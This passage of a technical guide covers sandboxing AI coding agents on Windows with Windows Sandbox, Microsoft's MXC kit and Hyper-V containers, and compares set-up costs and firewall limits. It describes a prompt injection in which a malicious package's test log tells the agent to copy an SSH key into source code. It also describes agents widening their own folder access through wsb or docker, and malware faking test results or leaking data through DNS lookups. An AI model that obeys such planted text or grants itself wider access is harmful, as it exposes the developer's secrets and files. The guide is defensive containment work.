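| Sign-ins and agent settings | Guest's user profile | Lost |
| Conversation history | Guest's user profile | Lost |
| npm's download cache | Guest's user profile | Lost |

The original archives in `C:\agent\tools` are unaffected. Closing the sandbox can't undo anything the agent did over the network, such as publishing a package or changing a record in an online database.

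If the conversation history is lost, an agent that spent an hour finding out why a test fails starts the next session without that knowledge. Balcarek suggests copying OpenClaw's settings folder to the host before closing. With Codex, a developer could do the same or keep its settings in another writable mapped folder. But such a folder usually contains sign-in credentials, and if a planted instruction has altered the agent's settings, the next session will load the altered version. Asking the agent to write a short summary in the project before closing is safer, because the developer can read the summary before reusing it.

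Unlike closing the sandbox, restarting it from its own Start menu keeps installed tools, sign-ins and saved conversations, but it stops any running agent or test. Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 22509* (2021) introduced this kind of restart in a preview version. If the logon command doesn't run again, the new PowerShell window will also lack the PATH from `setup.ps1`, but the developer can rerun the script by hand.

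### Getting the work out

The simplest way to keep the agent's work is to map the live checkout, the working copy the developer has open in an editor. Changes appear on the host immediately, with nothing to copy or merge. But the agent can delete unfinished work that exists nowhere else, along with the Git history that might have restored older versions. It can also read files that Git ignores, such as a `.env` file with database passwords.

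Mapping a separate clone takes one more command:

`git clone --no-hardlinks C:\src\invoices C:\agent\invoices`

The `--no-hardlinks` option makes Git copy the history files in full. Without it, when the clone and the original are on the same disk, Git normally saves space by having their history files share the same data. A program in the guest that overwrote one of these files would then damage the developer's own repository too.

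A clone contains only committed files, so `.env` and other ignored files are left out. This protects secrets, although the project may need a substitute file with harmless test values. After the agent commits its finished work, the developer fetches its branch from `C:\agent\invoices` into the original checkout, reads the differences and merges the good changes. If the agent deletes files, it can damage only the clone, but the files it writes could still be harmful if the developer runs them on the host.

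The third way needs no writable folder. The agent clones the project from a service such as GitHub onto the guest's disk and pushes its commits back to a new branch. Builds should run faster there than in a mapped folder, and the developer can review the branch as they would a colleague's. Pushed commits also survive if the laptop fails. But the guest needs a repository credential, which malware could steal, and closing the sandbox destroys any commits the agent has not pushed. The credential should cover only this repository and expire soon, and the service should reject direct pushes to the main branch.

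The separate clone is the best default for work on one laptop because it keeps unpushed commits and needs no repository credential in the guest. Pushing makes more sense when a team already reviews all changes on a server. The live checkout is hard to justify for an agent that works without approvals, since fetching a branch takes only seconds.

### The daily cost of provisioning

The time a developer spends waiting each day is the number of sessions multiplied by the start-up and installation time of each one:

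daily cost = sessions × (start-up + installation)

Published installation times vary, and most come from individual users. In the Japanese notes, installers took about 5 minutes in the guest, and Microsoft's Visual C++ runtime, which many programs need, took 10. *Windows Installer is very slow on Windows 11 24H2* (Namorzyny, 2025) describes a delay of exactly 2 minutes for every package in MSI, the standard Windows installer format, but on an ordinary PC.

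Both discussions attribute the problem to Smart App Control, a Windows feature that checks whether a program is trustworthy. The Japanese notes include commands that turn it off in the guest, with a warning never to run them on a real computer. Portable archives are a neater solution because they don't need an installer. Syracuse University's *Claude Code Setup* uses portable versions of Node.js, Git and Python in a script that prepares Windows computers for Claude Code.

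The table below compares three ways of preparing the `invoices` project. The 35-second start-up time is Cua's approximate figure, and the first row's tool time includes 5 minutes for a Node.js installer, in line with the Japanese notes. The other times are illustrative.

| Method | Start-up | Tools | Project packages | One session | Ten sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download and install everything | 0:35 | 7:00 | 3:00 | 10:35 | 1 h 46 min |
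| Use cached tool archives | 0:35 | 0:30 | 3:00 | 4:05 | 41 min |
| Cache the project's packages too | 0:35 | 0:30 | 1:00 | 2:05 | 21 min |

On these numbers, cached tools save 65 minutes over ten sessions, and cached packages save another 20. Someone who opens one sandbox a week loses about ten minutes with the slowest method, which may be less than the time it takes to build and update the cache.

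The clone keeps its `node_modules` folder between sessions. Reusing that folder is the simplest approach because nothing has to be installed, but any malicious package in it also carries over to the next session, which removes much of the benefit of a fresh guest. It is safer to put an archive of npm's download cache in the read-only tools folder, unpack it in the guest and run `npm ci --prefer-offline`. This command deletes the old `node_modules` folder and installs the exact versions the project lists, using cached downloads where it can. The developer has to refresh the archive when the project's packages change.

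Some agents also have a slow first start, which they repeat in every new sandbox. In a log that Balcarek published, OpenClaw took almost two minutes to prepare three plugins on its first start, although the installations took only about 25 seconds. The first reply then took about two minutes with the fastest model he tried and about half an hour with the slowest free ones.

The other way to reduce setup time is to open fewer sandboxes. In the example, setup for two sessions a day with no caching would take about 21 minutes, the same as for ten sessions with everything cached. The developer could keep one sandbox open for a morning of related tasks on the same project and close it before starting on an unfamiliar repository. However, a malicious package installed during one task can interfere with every later task in the session and use the same sign-in.

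## Sending an agent's commands into Windows Sandbox from the host

When the agent runs on the host, the guest doesn't need the sign-in or internet connection that Codex required in the `.wsb` example. The agent edits the clone from the host and sends only its commands, such as `npm test`, into the guest, so the developer can turn off the guest's network.

Some program has to carry each command into the guest and bring the result back. Windows 11 24H2 and later include a command-line tool for this, `wsb`, but it returns only part of the result and omits the command's output. Microsoft's MXC kit can also run commands in Windows Sandbox and returns their output, but it uses a feature that Microsoft labelled experimental and that had several weaknesses when it was released.

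### A session with `wsb`

The example below runs the tests of `invoices` in a guest without a network. It uses the separate clone in `C:\agent\invoices` and the archives in `C:\agent\tools`, including one of npm's download cache, `npm-cache.zip`. The developer adds an empty folder for results, `C:\agent\out`, and types these lines in PowerShell on the host:

```powershell
$config = '<Configuration><Networking>Disable</Networking>' +
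    '<ClipboardRedirection>Disable</ClipboardRedirection>' +
    '<vGPU>Disable</vGPU></Configuration>'
wsb start --config $config
wsb list

$id = '12345678-1234-1234-1234-1234567890AB'
wsb share --id $id -f C:\agent\tools -s C:\tools
wsb share --id $id -f C:\agent\invoices -s C:\source
wsb share --id $id -f C:\agent\out -s C:\out --allow-write

wsb connect --id $id
wsb exec --id $id -r ExistingLogin -c "cmd.exe /c C:\tools\test.cmd"
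Get-Content C:\agent\out\log.txt

wsb stop --id $id
```

`wsb start` creates the sandbox and returns its ID, which the developer copies into the `$id` line. A program that runs these commands can add `--raw` to get the output as JSON, which is easier to process. The `--config` option takes the same settings as a `.wsb` file, but as text on the command line.

Microsoft's reference for `wsb` uses the value `Disabled` to turn off the network, but its reference for `.wsb` files uses `Disable`. It is unclear whether Windows accepts both. The network is on by default, so if Windows ignored an unrecognised value, the guest would be online without any warning. A developer should try to open a web page from inside the guest before relying on the setting.

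`wsb list` shows each sandbox's ID, whether it is running or stopped, and how long it has been running. This helps after a script crashes and leaves a sandbox open.

`wsb share` makes a host folder visible in a running guest. The guest can write to the folder only if the developer adds `--allow-write`, which is a safer default than that of a `.wsb` file. Here the guest can read the tools and the clone but can write only to `C:\agent\out`. No `wsb` command unshares a folder, so a folder shared by mistake stays visible until the sandbox stops.

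`wsb connect` opens a window with the guest's desktop, `wsb exec` runs a command, and `wsb stop` shuts the sandbox down and closes its window. The remaining command, `wsb ip`, displays the guest's network address. This is useful when a program on the host has to contact one in the guest, but this session has no network.

The script `test.cmd`, which the developer saves in `C:\agent\tools`, does the work in the guest:

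```bat
@echo off
set "PATH=C:\apps\node;%PATH%"
robocopy C:\source C:\work /MIR /XD node_modules .git >nul
cd /d C:\work
if not exist C:\apps\ready.txt (
  mkdir C:\apps\node C:\apps\cache
  tar -xf C:\tools\node.zip -C C:\apps\node --strip-components=1
  tar -xf C:\tools\npm-cache.zip -C C:\apps\cache
  call npm ci --offline --cache C:\apps\cache >C:\out\log.txt 2>&1 || exit 1
  echo ok>C:\apps\ready.txt
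)
call npm test >C:\out\log.txt 2>&1
exit %ERRORLEVEL%
```

The `robocopy` line copies the project, without its Git history or installed packages, to the guest's own disk, so a test that deletes files can damage only that copy. On the first run, the script unpacks Node.js and installs the project's packages from the cache. On later runs, it copies only changed files and goes straight to the tests.

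A code formatter changes only the guest's copy of the files, so the script would have to place the formatted files in `C:\out` for the developer or the agent to copy back. If the agent wants to add a package to the project, the developer has to download it to the cache first and start a new guest. Packages that fetch more files from the internet during installation will fail to install. For a project that changes its packages every hour, these interruptions may outweigh the benefit of the closed network.

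### What `wsb exec` does not return

An agent needs a command's output as well as its exit code (a number the program returns when it ends, normally zero for success). If a test fails, the exit code shows only that something went wrong, and the model needs the name of the failed test and the error message to repair the code. Microsoft states that `wsb exec` returns the exit code but offers no way to retrieve the output, so `test.cmd` sends everything to `log.txt`, which the host reads afterwards.

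The log file solves the problem for commands that run and finish. It doesn't help with a command that waits for input, because `wsb exec` cannot send it any. A test runner that waits for file changes would also never return. Microsoft lists no time limit option for `wsb exec`, so the calling program has to set its own. When time runs out, it is safest to stop the whole sandbox, since ending `wsb exec` on the host may leave the command running in the guest.

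The `-r` option sets the account that runs the command, and both of its values have drawbacks. `ExistingLogin` uses the account logged in to the guest and fails if there is no active session, so the example runs `wsb connect` first. This opens a window on the developer's screen, even if nobody needs to see the tests run. The logon may also take a moment to finish, so a script should be able to retry the first `exec`.

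`System` needs no session or window. It runs the command under the account that Windows uses for its own services, which has more rights than an administrator. Those rights apply only within the guest, so they matter less than they would on the host. The account also has its own profile and no visible desktop, so a test that opens a browser window may behave differently. `System` suits unattended command-line tests, while `ExistingLogin` is closer to how a person would run the program.

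### Limiting what the agent can send

The commands above create a guest, but they don't make the agent use it. An agent that still has a shell on the host can run `npm test` there, for example when the guest fails to start. The developer has to turn off that shell in the agent's permission settings and allow a single script instead. The script, say `guest-test.ps1`, would contain the fixed `wsb exec` line and print the log.

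Allowing the agent to run `wsb` itself would be a serious mistake. It could give the guest write access to the developer's whole profile with one `wsb share` command, then delete the contents with one `wsb exec` command. This could happen even if the virtual machine worked exactly as designed. Microsoft's October 2026 announcement of MXC, reposted as *Microsoft Execution Containers*, makes the general point that an agent must not be able to grant itself more access.

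The same reasoning applies to the scripts. The agent's file-editing tool runs on the host, so the developer should limit it to `C:\agent\invoices`. If the agent could edit `guest-test.ps1`, it could add any command and run it on the host. If it could edit `test.cmd`, the damage would stay in the guest, but the test results would be unreliable.

The log needs similar caution because its text comes from code that nobody has checked. A malicious package can print instructions for the agent, such as a request to read an SSH key and paste it into a source file. The agent reads the log on the host, where the key is. Turning off the guest's network does not prevent this prompt injection, so the agent's access to host files must also be limited.

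Other developers have written wrappers that save some of this work. *wsbx* is a Rust library for controlling `wsb`. A developer writes `.networking(false)` and does not have to remember whether the value is `Disable` or `Disabled`. Its example for running a command reads only the exit code, as expected, since the library uses `wsb` underneath. The library is at version 0.1.0, so its interface may still change.

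WindowsSandboxMcp is an MCP server that makes a script like `guest-test.ps1` unnecessary, but a local MCP server runs on the host with the developer's rights. Before using one, the developer should check whether the agent can choose which folders the server shares. If it can, the server has the same weakness as unrestricted access to `wsb`.

### How MXC runs a command in the guest

Microsoft introduced the MXC kit at its June 2026 Build conference, in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026). Microsoft calls each kind of isolation in the kit a backend. The `windows_sandbox` backend solves the output problem by running a program inside the guest that sends a command's output to the host as the command runs.

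Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, reads the source code of that first release. In outline, the backend works like this:

1. A program on the host, `wxc-exec.exe`, reads a JSON file with the command, the policy and the name of the backend.
2. A second program, which keeps running in the background on the host, writes a `.wsb` file and manages the virtual machine.
3. The sandbox's logon command runs a script called `bootstrap.cmd`, and MXC's guest program starts.
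4. The guest program changes the guest's firewall so that it can communicate only with the host.
5. The host and the guest program exchange data over four TCP connections, TCP being the standard method for sending a reliable stream of data over a network. One carries control messages, and the others carry the command's input, its normal output and its error messages.

`wxc-exec.exe` returns the command's output and exit code to the caller, as if the command had run on the host. Input has its own connection, so the design also lets a program respond to a command's prompts, which `wsb exec` does not support.

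The generated `.wsb` file maps three folders into the sandbox. The two that hold the guest program and a copy of Python from the host are read-only. The third, which MXC calls the "rendezvous" directory, is writable and contains `bootstrap.cmd` and the logs. The file also disables graphics sharing and enables networking.

Because the start-up script, `bootstrap.cmd`, is in a writable folder, a malicious program in the guest could change it on the host's disk. If MXC did not write a fresh copy before the next start, the next virtual machine would run the altered version. Holmwood does not say whether MXC replaces the script.

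The backend also seems better suited to short Python scripts than to a project like `invoices`, because the list of folders includes neither a project folder nor Node.js. To run a JavaScript test suite this way, a developer would first have to find out how its files get into the guest.

### A firewall that admits only the host

The network has to be on because the four connections need it. To limit the exposure, the guest program deletes every existing firewall rule, then adds one that lets the host connect to the port it listens on and another that lets the guest connect to the host. It then sets the firewall to block all other traffic in both directions.

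An ordinary command in this guest cannot download a package, send a file to a website, or reach the router or an office database.

The rule for outgoing connections covers the host's address and, judging by the source comment that Holmwood quotes, isn't limited to one port. A command could therefore try to contact a test database or development server on the host, though the host's own firewall may block it. The guest may also be able to look up internet names if its DNS requests go to the same host address. Malware can send out small amounts of data by putting it in the names it looks up.

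As with the rule in `setup.ps1`, malware can delete these rules if MXC runs commands under the guest's normal account. Holmwood does not say which account MXC uses, but a program that the logon command starts would usually run under the normal one.

The `wsb` session above is safer in this respect because, with `Networking` set to `Disable`, the guest has no connection for malware to restore. The developer loses live output and input, but a log file is usually enough for an agent that mostly runs tests and builds, and I think having no network is the bigger advantage.

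### Weaknesses in the first release

The four connections were unencrypted, and a comment in the source left open whether that mattered. The lack of encryption is probably the least serious problem Holmwood reports. The traffic passes between the host and a guest on the same computer, so someone on the office Wi-Fi should not see it. A program with administrator rights on the host might record it, but could read the developer's files anyway. Encryption would not stop malware in the guest from interfering directly with MXC's guest program.

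The way MXC shut down the sandbox could do more harm. It used the Windows command `taskkill` with `/F` and `/IM`, which force every process with a given name to close, whoever started it. If a developer had opened a sandbox by hand to examine a suspicious download, MXC could close that sandbox too while cleaning up after a failed start, deleting everything in it. `wsb stop` avoids this because it needs the ID of a specific sandbox.

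MXC kept the virtual machine running and reused it for the next command, which is its most important weakness as a disposable environment. Holmwood warns that one script's side effects can persist into the next. A malicious package installed by one command could leave a program running in the background, replace the guest's copy of a tool, or read the files that a later command brings in.

A caller could easily overlook this because MXC offered the backend through what Holmwood calls its one-shot model, in which every run sets up an environment, executes the command and removes it, so a developer would reasonably expect a clean guest each time. MXC's Hyperlight backend, which uses a much smaller virtual machine, does restore a clean snapshot before each run.

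In its June 2026 instructions, Microsoft warned that nobody should treat any MXC profile as a security boundary yet. It also required developers to turn on an experimental option before using `windows_sandbox`.

### The backend in MXC 1.0

Microsoft released MXC 1.0 on 7 October 2026. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reports that it is generally available on Windows 11. The release has libraries for Rust, .NET and Node.js. Developers can either collect a command's output when it finishes or exchange data with the command while it runs.

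The Windows Sandbox backend is very probably still experimental, although the evidence is indirect. A copy of the project's instructions from August 2026 lists `windows_sandbox` among the experimental backends, although Microsoft had by then moved the macOS backend to the stable group. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of personal notes updated after the release, lists Windows Sandbox as an alternative to the default on Windows and says the virtual machine backends remain experimental. But the notes describe only two other backends under that heading. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) also lists microVM backends as experimental and does not mention Windows Sandbox.

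Neither of these accounts of 1.0 covers the unencrypted connections, the use of `taskkill` or the reuse of the virtual machine, so it is unknown whether Microsoft has fixed any of them. The day before the release, Microsoft removed the warning about security boundaries from its instructions. According to the notes, no backend changed when the warning was removed. Their author still treats MXC as protection against accidents, not against a determined attacker.

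A developer can check the three problems without waiting for Microsoft. The first two are visible in the source. Holmwood found the connections in `tcp_bridge.rs`, and searching the backend's folder for `taskkill` will show how it shuts down. To test for reuse, the developer can send one command that writes a file to the guest's disk, outside any shared folder, and then a separate command that tries to read it. If the second command succeeds, both ran in the same virtual machine.

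Most people who use MXC will not encounter this backend, because by default MXC on Windows runs commands in a process container, which restricts them on the host without starting a virtual machine. Copilot's local sandboxing uses the process container. So does Crabbox, a tool that runs commands from a local checkout, according to its manual, *Microsoft Execution Containers Provider*. An agent's settings page may therefore mention MXC even though the agent's commands share the host's kernel.

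### How often to replace the guest

Replacing a guest takes time, so reusing one is sometimes reasonable. The developer has to decide which commands can safely share it.

Take the fastest set-up from the `.wsb` example, which needs about 2 minutes and 5 seconds for start-up, tools and cached packages. Suppose that an agent works on ten tasks a day and runs 30 commands for each. The table compares three policies:

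| New guest for | Guests a day | Time spent on set-up | What a malicious package can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every command | 300 | 10 h 25 min | Its own command |
| Every task | 10 | 21 min | Later commands in the same task |
| Every day | 1 | 2 min | Every later task that day |

Starting a new Windows Sandbox guest for every command is impractical. Even without any tools to install, 300 starts of 35 seconds each would take almost three hours. An agent also often installs something with one command and uses it with the next, which would fail in a new guest.

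Keeping one guest all day instead of replacing it for every task saves 19 minutes, which is reasonable only if all ten tasks concern the same trusted project.

One guest per task is the better default. A script on the host can run `wsb start` when the developer opens a task and `wsb stop` when the task ends, so the agent never decides how long a guest runs. According to Microsoft's FAQ, two sandboxes can't run at once, so the script can't hide the two-minute wait by starting the next guest in advance.

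A compromised guest can still give false results within a task. A malicious package could replace the test program with one that always reports success, and the agent on the host would treat the tests as passed. Before merging the agent's changes, the developer can stop the guest, start a new one and run the tests again. This takes about two minutes and removes anything an earlier command left behind. It does not help if the malicious package is one of the project's dependencies, because the new guest will install it again.

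## Windows containers with Hyper-V isolation

With Windows containers, a developer can install Git, Node.js and the agent once in an image and start each session from a fresh copy, whereas Windows Sandbox requires unpacking them again in every session. Under Hyper-V isolation, each container runs in its own small virtual machine.

Docker, a widely used program for building and running containers, handles both steps. It also returns a command's exit code and output to the host, while `wsb exec` doesn't return the output. The drawbacks are that the guest has no desktop, some Windows software won't install in it, and it takes more work to set up than Windows Sandbox.

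### Images and containers

An image is a stack of read-only layers that hold the files a container starts with. The bottom layer is a base image, a reduced edition of Windows that Microsoft publishes. The developer writes a text file called a Dockerfile with instructions such as copying an archive or running a command, and Docker saves the results as further layers.

When the developer starts a container, Docker adds a writable layer on top of the image. This layer stores everything the agent changes outside shared folders. Knulst's *Deep dive into Windows Server Containers and Docker* shows that the layer is a `.vhdx` file on the host, the same kind of disk that Windows Sandbox uses for a session's changes. Deleting the container deletes that file and leaves the image unchanged.

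A team can share a finished image through a private registry, a server that stores images. Docker does not normally upload Microsoft's base layer there because the licence restricts its distribution, so each colleague's computer downloads that layer from Microsoft.

### Choosing a base image

Microsoft offers four base images, three of which matter here. The sizes on disk below come from *Nano Server x Server Core x Server* (ViniciusApolinario, 2021), a guide on Microsoft's community site. The first two download sizes come from the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2024). The third figure comes from Microsoft's *Overview of Windows Container base images* and is probably also a download size.

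| Base image | Download | On disk, October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Server | Under 100 MB | About 290 MB |
| Server Core | Just over 1 GB | 4.8 GB |
| Windows Server | 3.1 GB | 11.2 GB |

The sizes change a little every month, when Microsoft rebuilds the images with security updates.

Nano Server is small and can run Node.js and Python, but it has no PowerShell, which agents on Windows commonly use to run commands. It also lacks the Windows components that install updates and optional features. Server Core has PowerShell and supports .NET Framework, the older Microsoft platform that many company applications still need. The Windows Server image adds the remaining programming interfaces and support for graphics processors. ViniciusApolinario advises trying Server Core first and moving to the larger Windows Server image only if the software fails, which is sensible for an agent too.

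### One image, two isolation modes

The same image can run under process isolation or Hyper-V isolation, and the developer chooses the mode when starting the container. Under process isolation, the container gets its own view of the file system, the registry (Windows's settings database), network ports and process numbers, but shares the host's kernel.

Microsoft's *Isolation Modes* compares process isolation and Hyper-V isolation using a container that runs `ping` in an endless loop. Under process isolation, `docker top` lists the container's `ping` as process 3964, and PowerShell on the host lists it under the same process ID. Under Hyper-V isolation, `docker top` still lists `ping`, but PowerShell on the host doesn't. The host shows only a `vmwp` worker process for the container, which Ilgayev also found behind Windows Sandbox.

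Windows Server defaults to process isolation, while Windows 10 and 11 Pro and Enterprise default to Hyper-V isolation. A developer who moves a script from a laptop to a build server could therefore stop running containers in a virtual machine without noticing. Including `--isolation=hyperv` in every command prevents this.

Since the October 2018 update to Windows 10, developers can also choose process isolation on a laptop, but only for development and testing. Scherer's *How to run lightweight Windows Containers on Windows 10* reports that these containers normally start faster, use fewer resources and show their processes in the host's Task Manager. Those are good reasons to use process isolation for a program the developer wrote. But an agent that installs packages without asking runs a lot of untrusted code, and Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about containers* recommends Hyper-V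 isolation for such code.

### After `docker run --isolation=hyperv`

Knulst describes the start-up as Microsoft designed it for Windows Server 2016. Some details may have changed since, but the outline is as follows:

1. Docker asks a Windows service on the host to create a container from the image.
2. The service starts a utility virtual machine, which contains only what Windows needs to host a container.
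3. The utility virtual machine runs its own kernel, along with a program that takes instructions from the host.
4. That program starts one container, which runs the command the developer typed.

The utility virtual machine is read-only, so nothing written to it survives. PowerShell's `Get-VM` command does not list it, but a developer can find forgotten containers with `docker ps -a` instead.

To save time, Windows boots the utility virtual machine once and saves a copy of its memory just before it would load a container. Later containers start from that copy. Windows Sandbox uses the same technique with its saved boot.

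A container with Hyper-V isolation gets its system files from its image, while Windows Sandbox gets them from the host. An agent on a Windows 11 laptop can therefore use a Windows Server 2019 container to test a program on the version that the company's servers run, which is impossible in Windows Sandbox.

### A Dockerfile for an agent

This example packages Codex for the `invoices` project. It uses the files already in `C:\agent\tools`: `codex.exe` and the archives of Node.js, Git and npm's download cache. The developer saves the following text there under the name `Dockerfile`:

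```dockerfile
# escape=`
FROM mcr.microsoft.com/windows/servercore:ltsc2022

COPY node.zip git.zip C:/setup/
RUN mkdir C:\node C:\git C:\codex && `
    tar -xf C:\setup\node.zip -C C:\node --strip-components=1 && `
    tar -xf C:\setup\git.zip -C C:\git
COPY codex.exe C:/codex/
RUN setx /M PATH "%PATH%;C:\node;C:\git\cmd;C:\codex"
RUN git config --global --add safe.directory C:/work
RUN node --version && git --version && codex --version

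COPY npm-cache.zip C:/setup/
RUN mkdir C:\npm-cache && tar -xf C:\setup\npm-cache.zip -C C:\npm-cache
ENV npm_config_cache=C:\npm-cache

WORKDIR C:\work
CMD ["powershell.exe", "-NoLogo"]
```

The first line makes the backtick the line-continuation character, because Windows paths use the backslash. `FROM` names the base image, `COPY` copies files from the host into the image, and `RUN` executes a command inside the image during the build.

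The `setx` line adds the tools to the PATH permanently, so a set-up script doesn't have to add them at each start. A Dockerfile for Google's Cobalt project uses the same command and the same Git setting for a shared folder. It also turns on long file paths, which can help with the deeply nested folders of JavaScript packages.

The last line in the first group of `RUN` lines starts each tool once. If Codex needs a system library that Server Core lacks, the build fails at this line, and the developer finds out before the first session.

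The Dockerfile adds the npm cache near the end because Docker reuses the layers above a changed instruction, so refreshing the cache doesn't make Docker unpack Node.js and Git again. The build copies the project's packages but runs none of them, which keeps a malicious dependency from installing itself in the image.

An API key should never go into a Dockerfile, because it would stay in the image, where every later container and every colleague with a copy could read it.

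This command builds the image and names it `invoices-agent`:

`docker build --pull -m 4GB -t invoices-agent C:\agent\tools`

The `--pull` option fetches the newest version of the base image. The `-m` option sets the container's memory limit. Without it, a container under Hyper-V isolation on a laptop gets about 1 GB, and a large installation can fail with an out-of-memory error even if the host has plenty of free memory.

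### Starting a session

With the image built, one command opens a session:

```powershell
docker run --rm -it --isolation=hyperv -m 4GB `
    -v C:\agent\invoices:C:\work invoices-agent
```

The `-v` option mounts the separate clone in `C:\agent\invoices` as `C:\work` in the container, with write access. `-it` connects the container to the developer's own PowerShell window, and `--rm` deletes the container when the session ends. The developer types `codex`, signs in with a one-time code and describes the task. Typing `exit` afterwards ends the session and leaves only the image and the clone.

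Codex's own Windows sandbox may not work inside a container, since its elevated mode depends on separate accounts and firewall rules. If it fails, the developer can give Codex full access, which extends to the container and the clone but not to the laptop's other files. The container still needs a network connection to reach the model, and any program in it can read the Codex sign-in credentials, as in Windows Sandbox.

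One advantage over working in a sandbox window is that the agent appears in an ordinary terminal on the host, so the developer can keep it next to the editor and copy text from it without sharing the host's clipboard with the guest.

### Keeping the agent on the host

Docker also suits the other arrangement, in which the agent stays on the host and sends only its commands to the guest:

```powershell
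docker run -d --name task --isolation=hyperv --network none -m 4GB `
    -v C:\agent\invoices:C:\source:ro invoices-agent ping localhost -t

$copy = 'robocopy C:\source C:\work /MIR /XD node_modules .git >nul'
docker exec task cmd /c "$copy & npm ci --offline"
docker exec task cmd /c "$copy & npm test"

docker rm -f task
```

The first command starts a container in the background with no network and a read-only view of the clone. The endless `ping` only keeps the container running. Each `docker exec` copies the current files to the container's own disk and runs a command there. The final line deletes the container.

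`docker exec` prints the command's output as it runs and returns its exit code, and with `-i` it also accepts input. It doesn't need the log file or open desktop session that `wsb` required. Unlike MXC's Windows Sandbox backend, the container needs no network for this.

As with `wsb`, the developer should let the agent run only a fixed script, which here contains the `docker exec` lines. Otherwise, the agent could give a container write access to all of `C:\` with a single `docker` command. Docker warns that any member of `docker-users`, the Windows group that lets an ordinary account manage Windows containers, effectively has administrator rights on the host.

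Several containers can run at the same time, so several agents can each have their own, and a script can start the next task's container before the current task ends. A developer should count on running only one Windows Sandbox at a time. Microsoft's licence doesn't limit the number of containers on Windows Pro and Enterprise for development and testing, but it allows only two with Hyper-V isolation on Windows Server Standard.

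### Where to keep things between sessions

Windows Sandbox offers a choice between a mapped folder and losing the data. Docker has more options:

| Place | After `docker run --rm` ends | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Kept, and containers can't change it | Tools and the npm cache |
| Container's writable layer | Deleted | Temporary files and sign-ins |
| Mounted host folder | Kept | The clone |
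| Named volume | Kept | Agent history, with care |

A named volume is storage that Docker manages on the host and can attach to any container. To keep Codex's conversations, the developer could add `-v codex-state:C:\state -e CODEX_HOME=C:\state` to the run command. The volume would also hold the sign-in and the agent's settings, so it would carry the same risks as a mapped settings folder. Using a separate volume for each project limits the damage, and `docker volume rm codex-state` deletes the volume.

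If the developer leaves out `--rm`, the container stays on disk after it stops, and `docker start -ai` restarts it with its files and installed tools intact. This is useful for a task spread over two days, and Windows Sandbox has no equivalent.

The `docker commit` command turns a container into a new image. If an agent spends an hour getting a difficult project to compile, the developer can save the result for every later session. But the new image would also contain anything else the agent had left behind, such as a hidden program or a saved sign-in. A Dockerfile is a better record because a colleague can read it and rebuild the image from scratch. The developer can ask the agent which steps worked and add those to the file.

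The next table adds a container to the earlier comparison for `invoices`. The Windows Sandbox times are unchanged, and the container's 10-second start time is an assumption.

| Method | Start-up | Tools | Project packages | Ten sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Sandbox, everything afresh | 0:35 | 7:00 | 3:00 | 1 h 46 min |
| Windows Sandbox, cached tools and packages | 0:35 | 0:30 | 1:00 | 21 min |
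| Container from the image | 0:10 | 0:00 | 1:00 | 12 min |

On these numbers, the image saves more than an hour and a half a day compared with installing everything afresh, but only nine minutes compared with a well-prepared sandbox. Downloading Server Core and building the image also take time, and the developer has to repeat the build about once a month. The image saves more time when the tools are larger. C++ build tools that take half an hour to install would have to be reinstalled in each new Windows Sandbox session, but in an image they are installed only at each rebuild.

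### Memory and start-up times

Microsoft's *Windows container requirements* lists the least memory a container needs to start and run simple commands. The figures are for Windows Server 2016:

| Base image | Process isolation | Hyper-V isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Server | 40 MB | 130 MB, plus a 1 GB page file |
| Server Core | 50 MB | 325 MB, plus a 1 GB page file |

A page file is disk space that Windows uses when memory runs short. The second kernel and its services add 275 MB of memory to a Server Core container, which is little compared with what a compiler or a test browser needs.

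Docker's `-m` option, which limits a container's memory, works differently under Hyper-V isolation and process isolation. *Merge pull request #32724 from PatrickLang/patricklang-win-memory*, an addition to Docker's manual, gives an example with a 2 GB limit. Under Hyper-V isolation, Windows created a virtual machine with about 2.5 GB, enough for the limit and a small operating system. Under process isolation, Windows reported the host's full 16 GB to programs in the container, although the limit still applied. A build tool that bases its number of jobs on the reported memory could then start too many and fail.

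Three agents with 4 GB limits could use about 13.5 GB in total, if each virtual machine needs the same extra half gigabyte. A 16 GB laptop would have only about 2.5 GB left for Windows, the editor and the browser.

Precise start-up times for Windows are harder to find. According to Microsoft's *Define Windows Server and Hyper-V containers and isolation modes*, a container under Hyper-V isolation starts "in seconds", much faster than a virtual machine with a full copy of Windows. Microsoft's FAQ adds that containers start and run faster under process isolation, but it gives no figures either.

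Measurements on Linux give some idea of the gap. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) measured start times with images already on the disk and found that an ordinary Docker container took 0.57 seconds, while one from Kata Containers, which runs each container in a virtual machine, took 1.9 seconds. Windows is a larger system, so the extra time there could well be longer than 1.3 seconds.

A developer can measure both modes with the finished image:

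```powershell
Measure-Command { docker run --rm --isolation=hyperv invoices-agent cmd /c exit }
Measure-Command { docker run --rm --isolation=process invoices-agent cmd /c exit }
```

The first run of each should not count, since Windows may still be preparing its saved copy of the virtual machine. The result determines how often replacing the guest is practical. At 10 seconds per container, using a new one for each of 300 commands a day would add 50 minutes, so one container per task remains the better default. At 2 seconds, the total would be only 10 minutes, although each container would still have to install the project's packages before it could run a test.

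### Matching the image to the host

Windows programs call the kernel through system libraries, which Microsoft traditionally shipped with the kernel. Under process isolation, a container brings its own libraries but uses the host's kernel, and a mismatch between them can stop the container from starting or make it behave unpredictably. *Hyper-V Powering Windows Features* (nickeaton, 2019) gives this as the reason Windows 10 wraps containers in a virtual machine. The virtual machine can run a kernel that matches the container image even if the host's kernel does not.

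Microsoft has since loosened the rule. *Windows Server 2022 and beyond for containers* (ViniciusApolinario, 2021) announced that Windows Server 2022 images can run on any build of Windows 11 in either mode, though Microsoft released support for process isolation as a preview. *Announcing Public Preview of Window Server 2025 on Azure Kubernetes Service* (Akarsh, 2025) reports that the same images also run on Windows Server 2025.

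The Dockerfile above uses the `ltsc2022` image for this reason. On Windows 11 24H2 or later, the developer could change the tag to `ltsc2025`, because the 2025 images and that release share build number 26100. A newer image may not run on an older host. A Windows 10 computer probably needs `ltsc2019`, since Microsoft offered 2022 images for Windows 10 only as a temporary preview in 2021.

Process isolation can still fail when the host and image have the same Windows Server version but different updates. In the forum thread *Windows Server 2025 Docker won't run any 2025 images in process isolation*, a user's servers ran the first release of Windows Server 2025 and could not start current 2025 images. Updating the host solved the problem.

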